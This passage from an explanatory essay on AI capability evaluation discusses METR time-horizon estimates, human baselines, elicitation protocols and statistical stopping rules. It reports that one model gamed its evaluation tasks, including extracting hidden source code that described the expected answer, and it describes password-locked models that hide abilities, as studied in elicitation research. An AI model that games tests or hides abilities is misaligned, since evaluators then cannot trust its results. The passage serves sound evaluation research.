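| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks left out | 3 h 28 min |
| Successful cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |
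| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a somewhat different set of tasks | under 1 h |

METR also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It then projected how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months, with a worst-case estimate of about 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying, so none of these corrections changed its conclusion. METR only had to show that its plausible errors were too small to matter, which didn't require finding the model's exact limit. This is a weaker claim than a true upper bound, but an evaluator can support it. The conclusion still relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified.

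This approach gave no usable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
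| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data on several informative long tasks.

Like a refusal, a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting such runs as failures could set an upper bound on the model's ability too low, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

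### People who give up

A time horizon also depends on how evaluators treat people who fail. METR sets the length of most tasks by paying professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For HCAST, its largest task collection, it kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The rest included failures and attempts with other problems, such as using forbidden AI tools.

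Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out people who failed. Measuring how people's chance of success rises with time would take many more attempts. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of expertise. METR's pay scheme encouraged some of these failures, because a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing or quitting and then starting another task.

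A contributor to HCAST objects to this method in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The contributor doesn't quite trust the times, because METR gave people an incentive to drop tasks when they made no progress, stopped most attempts at eight hours, and averaged only the successes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, many of which people failed more than half the time.

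Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.8 hours. If the third person had kept going and eventually finished, they would have taken more than six hours, and the mean of all three times would be more than 3.6 hours. Survival analysis is a statistical method that uses unfinished attempts in this way. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says that using it would increase its task lengths. Models' time horizons would also rise, because the same successes would count as longer work.

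METR's scoring counts a model that quits as having failed but leaves out people who quit. This is defensible for setting task lengths, because someone who got bored after twenty minutes provides little information about how long the work takes, but it isn't a fair way to compare people's abilities with models'. When Kwa and colleagues scored people by the same rule as models, their 50% time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because people had an incentive to quit. A model may also stop early because of incentives from its training, so an evaluator who allows for incentives when scoring people should check whether the model needs the same allowance.

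### Elicitation protocols

An elicitation protocol sets out in advance how hard the evaluator will try to get the model to perform well. METR's 2024 guidelines divide tasks into a development set, which evaluators use to find and fix problems, and a test set for the final score. Without this division, evaluators could keep adjusting the scaffold until it happened to suit the test tasks.

Evaluators continue with the development set until they have dealt with every spurious failure and either all the other major types of failure or the five most important. New types appear as evaluators fix the old ones. They then run the test set and explain every run that still counts as a failure, so that an outside reviewer can check their decisions. Low success on easy tasks may mean the elicitation is inadequate.

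At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests asking another team to try to improve it, which tests that claim much better than further failed runs in the same set-up.

METR still uses this two-stage design. It chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs each test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs that needed a larger token budget. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

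The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds rules from ordinary experimental practice. Under these rules, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a small pilot study, and report failed elicitation attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute cites research in which better elicitation raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

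An evaluator can also test the protocol on a model with a known hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* trains models to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, then measures how well elicitation methods recover those abilities without the password. If the protocol can't bring out the known ability, its failure to find an ability in a new model is poor evidence that the new model lacks it. Success on the known ability is less informative about the new model, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to bring out than one a model fails to use out of habit.

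### When to stop sampling

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can ever do a task can stop at the first verified success. But the evaluator shouldn't then report one divided by the number of runs as the model's success rate. For a true rate *p*, that fraction averages *p* ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*). A model that succeeds 20% of the time would appear on average to succeed 40% of the time, because some series happen to end after one or two runs.

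If all *n* runs fail, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3/*n*. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the same rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations. If 150 conversations in a row contain no new kind of situation, fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one. The paper notes that the 95% level is only approximate when someone applies the rule after every conversation, because the calculation assumes *n* was fixed in advance.

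An evaluator can avoid this problem by setting the maximum before starting, for example by stopping at the first success or after 30 failures.

Evaluators who want to check the results after every run and stop whenever they like can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough to be valid at every stopping point. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to benchmarks. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide whether an error rate is above or below a threshold. Sampling continues until the whole interval lies on one side. After *n* runs, the interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

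*r* = √[ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/δ) / (2*n*)],

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, it would take 296 straight failures to show that a success rate is below 10%, compared with 29 under a plan fixed in advance. Most of the difference arises because this formula is crude near 0%, and the rest is the price of being able to stop at any time.

Precision rules suit an evaluator who wants to estimate a rate without testing it against a threshold. Pilditch's software stops running trials once the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. Under the statistical model, this interval has a 97% probability of containing the true rate. In nine tests with a chosen width of five percentage points, stopping early cut the number of planned trials by 57 to 97% and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100.

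When a model's success rate is near 0%, the interval around the estimate can become narrow before a rare success appears. The software therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is when estimated performance is below 1%. The nine main tests didn't trigger this safeguard, because even the weakest model scored about 5%. They also used about 200 questions with ten repetitions each, so the method would probably save less in an agent evaluation with twenty tasks.

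*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) finds diminishing returns after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Estimates can still be rough at that point. With 30 runs and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

### An invented report

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 20 tasks, and the model solves six. The evaluator writes in a first draft of the report that the model can do 30% of the tasks. The evaluator then examines the failures and finds that two tasks are broken because their verifiers reject correct solutions. The evaluator removes both and runs the model five more times on each of the other 18. Of these 90 new runs, 28 succeed. The model solves ten tasks at least once and seven at least twice.

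| Result | Calculation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 28 of 90 runs | The estimated chance that one try succeeds on a task like these |
| 56% | 10 of 18 tasks | The share of tasks the model solved at least once in five runs |
| 39% | 7 of 18 tasks | The share it solved at least twice in five runs |

The draft's 30% was close to the success rate a user with one try could expect, but it understated how many of the tasks the model can do. The model was capable of at least four of the tasks it failed in the first round.

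The 31% is a less precise estimate for similar tasks than 90 runs might suggest, because the runs covered only 18 tasks. Suppose the ten solved tasks had 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 successes. The 95% margin of error is then about ±7 percentage points for the average success rate on these 18 tasks, but about ±18 points for similar tasks in general. One run at each of 90 different tasks would have reduced the second margin to about ±10 points, but would not have shown which failures repeat.

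The 56% includes three tasks that the model solved only once, and verifier errors could explain some of them. If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of bad solutions, a task the model can't do has about a 10% chance of at least one false success in five runs, but only a 0.4% chance of two or more. The 39%, which requires two successes, is therefore less vulnerable to occasional errors. But it misses some real ability, since a task with a true success rate of 20% has only a 26% chance of two or more successes in five runs. It also doesn't protect against a loophole that the model can use every time. The evaluator should read the three single successes and check the other seven solved tasks for cheating. If all ten tasks have a genuine solution, 56% is the correct share of tasks the model has shown it can do.

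Eight tasks remain unsolved after five runs each. The success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 45%, so the report shouldn't list them as beyond the model. The evaluator could run each task five more times. If all 40 new runs failed, the average success rate on the eight tasks would be below about 7% with 95% confidence. The first five runs of each task can't count towards this bound, because the evaluator selected these tasks for failing in those runs.

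Even the 7% would apply only to the same scaffold, instructions and budget. If the transcripts show that the model quit early in many of these runs, the evaluator should change the set-up before running more. If the model attempted a task only once and failed, the report can state that it failed and how the run ended, but not that the model is unable to do the task.
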